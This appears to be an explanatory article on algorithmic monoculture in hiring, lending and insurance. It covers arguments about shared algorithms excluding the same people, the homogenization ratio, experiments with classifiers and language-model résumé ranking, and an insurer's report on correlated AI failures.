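These replies are convincing when algorithms make the whole decision and firms fill a fixed number of posts, but less so for screening, where an algorithm decides whose application a person will read. Screening is Creel's main concern in later work. Hedden and Raghavan think that reaching a human reader is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. But a human reader can notice that the algorithm has made a mistake, and no reader has that chance if every firm screens out the same person.

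Hedden and Raghavan's argument also depends on the number of places being fixed. They extend it to lending because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. The argument fits less well if a lender rejects everyone above a certain level of estimated risk, because a shared algorithm can then overestimate one borrower's risk without any other borrower gaining. And if all lenders underestimate risk in the same way, they will all make bad loans at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who say that credit-assessment methods converged before the 2008 financial crisis and then failed together when the economy changed.

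### Lotteries for scarce places

Separate algorithms might seem fairer than a shared one, even if the same number of people miss out, because they give more people some chance. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that when people have claims of unequal strength to something that can't be shared, fairness calls for a weighted lottery. If three applicants for one place had claims with strengths of 5, 3 and 2, their chances would be 50%, 30% and 20%. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on this view to argue for some randomness in such decisions.

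Creel's preferred remedy for exclusion in hiring is for individual firms to randomize their screening. Suppose ten firms use the same algorithm, and each also picks one in ten of the applicants below the cutoff at random for a human to read. Someone below the cutoff who applies to all ten would then have a 65% chance that at least one firm reads their application, instead of no chance. If the firms can't read more applications in total, the randomly chosen applicants displace some who scored above the cutoff. This means losing stronger applicants if the scores are accurate, but it does little harm if applicants near the cutoff differ mainly by luck.

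Hedden and Raghavan doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery, and suggest that fairness may require giving the place to the person with the strongest claim. They add that even on Broome's view, intermediate chances aren't always fairer. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the place to the stronger one is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. This is a good reply to the idea that separate algorithms are fair merely because their results are unpredictable, but it doesn't count against a properly weighted lottery, which would give exactly 90% and 10%. As they point out, a shared algorithm can include a lottery, so the case for randomization is as much a reason to add one as to avoid monoculture.

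### Effort, gaming and untried candidates

Monoculture might also leave people with too little control over their prospects. If every firm receives the same score, an applicant can't learn from one rejection and do better at the next interview. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would account for changes such as further education. They also doubt that more control is always good. In Peng and Garg's model, applicants facing separate algorithms can improve their results by sending more applications, which favors those with the time and money to do so.

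The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives people one target to game. Learning which words a program rewards may greatly raise an applicant's score on that program only, whereas getting better at the job would raise every score a little. Getting better at the job should therefore be worth more when there are many algorithms. But an applicant could still pick one firm and game its algorithm. A shared algorithm that averages many scores might discourage gaming better than separate firms do, because a trick that raises one score barely moves the average.

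College admissions show how hard it is to say which system gives people more control. Suppose half of colleges accept only the SAT and half accept only the ACT, a rival admissions exam. A student who can prepare for both can apply to every college. If every college starts accepting either exam, students who prepare for only one can also apply everywhere, but the student who prepared for both loses an advantage over them.

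Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more persuasive, that a monoculture may stop trying out people whose ability is uncertain. If the first few recruiters happen to ignore someone's profile, a platform may rate the person as a weak candidate and stop showing the profile to other recruiters. It then never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this with a simulation in which 1,000 people choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, and each person takes the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, they may never return to a good option that starts with a run of bad luck. If separate groups keep separate records, it is more likely that at least one group will keep choosing it. Splitting people into more groups made it more likely that their combined records would identify the better option. Hedden and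 Raghavan also prove that separate records do better whenever the series of choices is long enough.

In hiring, firms can't all choose the same person, so even firms that share an algorithm have to try some lower-ranked candidates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this too, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms that decided separately still made better choices overall than firms that shared an algorithm, and learned more about who the best candidates were. But when the shared algorithm pooled all the firms' initial information, the firms made much better choices than in either of those cases, and learned about as much as firms that decided separately.

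Real platforms also experiment deliberately by sometimes showing results they aren't sure about. Danielle Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. The method gives a bonus to candidates the algorithm is uncertain about, and it selected a more diverse group than methods that ranked people by estimated quality alone. Deliberately trying such candidates may therefore do more than switching from one vendor to several.

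### Counting the people who fail everywhere

The theoretical arguments can't show how often real systems fail the same people. For that, Bommasani and colleagues use their ratio for outcome homogenization. With k decision-makers whose failure rates are f₁ to fₖ, it is

share of people who fail everywhere / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Suppose three lenders reject 20%, 25% and 40% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject 2% of applicants. If all three actually reject 6%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 3. The ratio can't exceed 10 here, because the most lenient lender rejects only 20% of applicants. As with error correlation, the excess depends on the null model, which here assumes that a given lender is equally likely to reject any applicant.

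A version for social groups uses each group's failure rates instead of each person's results. Suppose two systems both fail the same 10% of people, and those people are spread evenly across all groups. The ratio for individuals is 10%/1%, or 10. But every group has a failure rate of 10% with both systems, so the ratio for groups is 1, which doesn't show that both systems fail the same people.

Bommasani and colleagues used these measures to test whether algorithms that share components are more likely to fail the same people. In one set of experiments, they trained simple classifiers to make several predictions about each person. From US census records, for example, the classifiers predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They counted a person as failed everywhere if all the predictions about that person were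 wrong. They compared classifiers trained on records of the same people with classifiers each trained on a separate random sample of people.

Across three datasets and four kinds of classifier, training on the same people generally led to more shared failure than training on separate samples. The individual classifiers' error rates were almost identical in both conditions, so checking each system's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. In some settings the two conditions gave similar results, and in a few the separate samples produced more shared failure. Few people fail everywhere, so the ratio is sensitive to chance. In the census data, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but clearly higher for individuals.

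Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether models built on the same pretrained model share more failures. They adapted CLIP, a large pretrained image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and compared the adapted models with models of the same design that they trained from scratch on those photographs. The models trained from scratch shared the most failures, although the researchers had expected the models built on CLIP to share more. CLIP's much larger collection of training images may have kept the adapted models from picking up peculiarities of the celebrity photographs.

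Shared failure also depended on the method of adaptation. It was higher when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP than when they retrained the entire model. They found the same pattern with RoBERTa, a language model, when they compared failure rates by gender on four kinds of text. But a method that leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much shared failure as retraining all of them. The share of parameters that two systems have in common therefore poorly predicts how many failures they share.

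These experiments support the idea that shared training data can cause shared failures, but they don't show that using a common pretrained model always increases them. They also measure whether models for different tasks fail the same person, which is not quite the same as several employers rejecting one applicant for similar jobs.

*Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) compared commercial text, image and speech classifiers on 11 datasets and found inputs that every available classifier got wrong. When one classifier improved over time, the number of these shared failures rarely fell. Most of the improvement was on inputs that another classifier already got right.

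The ratio can rise even though nobody is worse off. Suppose three services each misclassify 20% of inputs and all three fail on 4%. Independent errors would produce 0.8%, so the ratio is 5. If one service halves its error rate but corrects only inputs that another service already got right, all three still fail on 4%, and the ratio doubles to 10. Some of that service's customers benefit, but all three services still fail the same people as before. If the corrections had been spread evenly over the service's mistakes, universal failures would have halved. In practice, universal failures rarely fell, which suggests that they were harder cases, though some may also have been labeling errors in the datasets, which no improvement in a service can fix.

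The number of available jobs or loans doesn't limit this kind of failure. When a speech recognition program misunderstands one speaker, no other speaker has to benefit. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work for a similar reason. Their argument about hiring depends on there being a fixed number of positions, each of which only one person can fill.

### Hiring with language models

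Kim and colleagues simulated a job market closer to current practice, in which firms used the 20 language models from their test with real résumés. All the firms had the same job description, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. An applicant counted as excluded if no firm interviewed them. They varied the number of firms from 1 to 20.

If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 firms. When each firm instead picked one of the language models at random, about 20% were. The homogenization ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, is therefore roughly 63. Applying to 20 such firms gave an applicant about the same chance of at least one interview as applying to five or six firms that ranked at random.

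Some of the firms will have picked the same model, since 20 firms choosing at random from 20 models use about 13 different ones on average. But 13 independent rankings would have excluded only 2 to 3% of applicants, so firms sharing a model explains little of the result.

The ratio of 63 is large partly because there are 20 firms. If all 20 had used the same ranking, they would have excluded 75% of applicants, for a ratio of about 237. With two firms, the ratio could not exceed 1.33, even if their decisions were identical. The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare markets with different numbers of firms, and the share of people excluded is often more informative.

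Agreement between the firms isn't all error, either. They were filling the same kind of job, so perfect judges would all have interviewed the same applicants and excluded the other 75%. The models' ratings did share errors, but the 20% doesn't measure how many applicants deserved an interview and never got one.

The simulation helps to reconcile Creel's concern with Hedden and Raghavan's reply. If 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants, the average is five interviews per applicant, however the firms rank them. If the rankings are unrelated, nearly everyone gets at least one interview. If the firms all use the same ranking, a quarter of the applicants get 20 interviews each and the rest get none. The firms then have the same number of jobs to fill but far fewer people to choose from.

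Kim and colleagues also simulated the kind of market that Peng and Garg describe, in which applicants prefer some firms to others, and report that the hiring results reflect the theoretical predictions. In that theory, when firms must fill their posts, more similar rankings help the applicants who are hired, because they are more likely to get the job they wanted most. A shared model can therefore leave more people without an interview while helping those who are hired get jobs they prefer.

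### Shared suppliers and shared errors

Institutions can fail together because they depend on the same supplier or because their separate systems make the same mistakes. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, calls dependence on common providers, models or infrastructure "concentration", according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). The report uses "correlation" for systems that behave alike because they have similar data, designs or decision rules, even if no supplier has an outage.

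Correlated failures are a particular risk for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of an AI-related claim in a given year, so that it averages one claim a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more claims in a year is less than one in ten million. If all the companies fail together, the average is still one claim a year, but each year there is a 1% chance of 100 claims at once, which could bankrupt an insurer that has set aside money for only a few.

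The report groups risks by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. Other risks have identifiable causes but could affect many companies at once, and some involve errors where liability is unclear. The most serious are systemic risks whose size and causes nobody can really determine in advance. The report suggests that governments may have to share the largest losses with insurers, as some already do for terrorism and natural disasters.

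The researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, so the study is evidence of what insurers worry about. It doesn't measure how often AI systems fail together or how costly those failures are, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Its risk categories are purely conceptual and come without probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026).

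The report's example of a shared dependency is the global computer outage of 2024, when a faulty security software update disabled about 8.5 million devices. The outage was a clear case of concentration, but it did not directly involve AI and provides little evidence about whether separately built AI systems make the same errors.

The report lists rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. Insurers showed little sign of adding exclusions for AI in August 2026. Cueto cites a Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than excluding it.

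Counting suppliers is not a reliable way to find either kind of risk. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model or cloud service, so that one outage stops both. Bommasani and colleagues note that a hiring vendor can adapt its algorithm for each client and that the client can add other information, so one vendor's customers may not all make the same decisions. They also cite Engler's 2021 analysis of the algorithms US colleges use to manage enrollment. Five to ten prominent vendors sold them, but the vendors' methods were so similar that students might get much the same results from all of them.

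An outage is obvious within minutes, but systems that share an error keep running. Each institution sees only its own decisions, so the pattern may emerge only when complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits accumulate across many companies. A bank that wrongly turns down a borrower may never find out, and it is even less likely to learn that other banks made the same mistake.

Zurich recommends that companies trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to an alternative or keep critical work going without AI. A switching test is a good check on concentration because it shows whether the backup works when the main system is down. To find shared errors, a company would also have to run both systems on past cases with known outcomes and count how many of the main system's mistakes the backup repeats.
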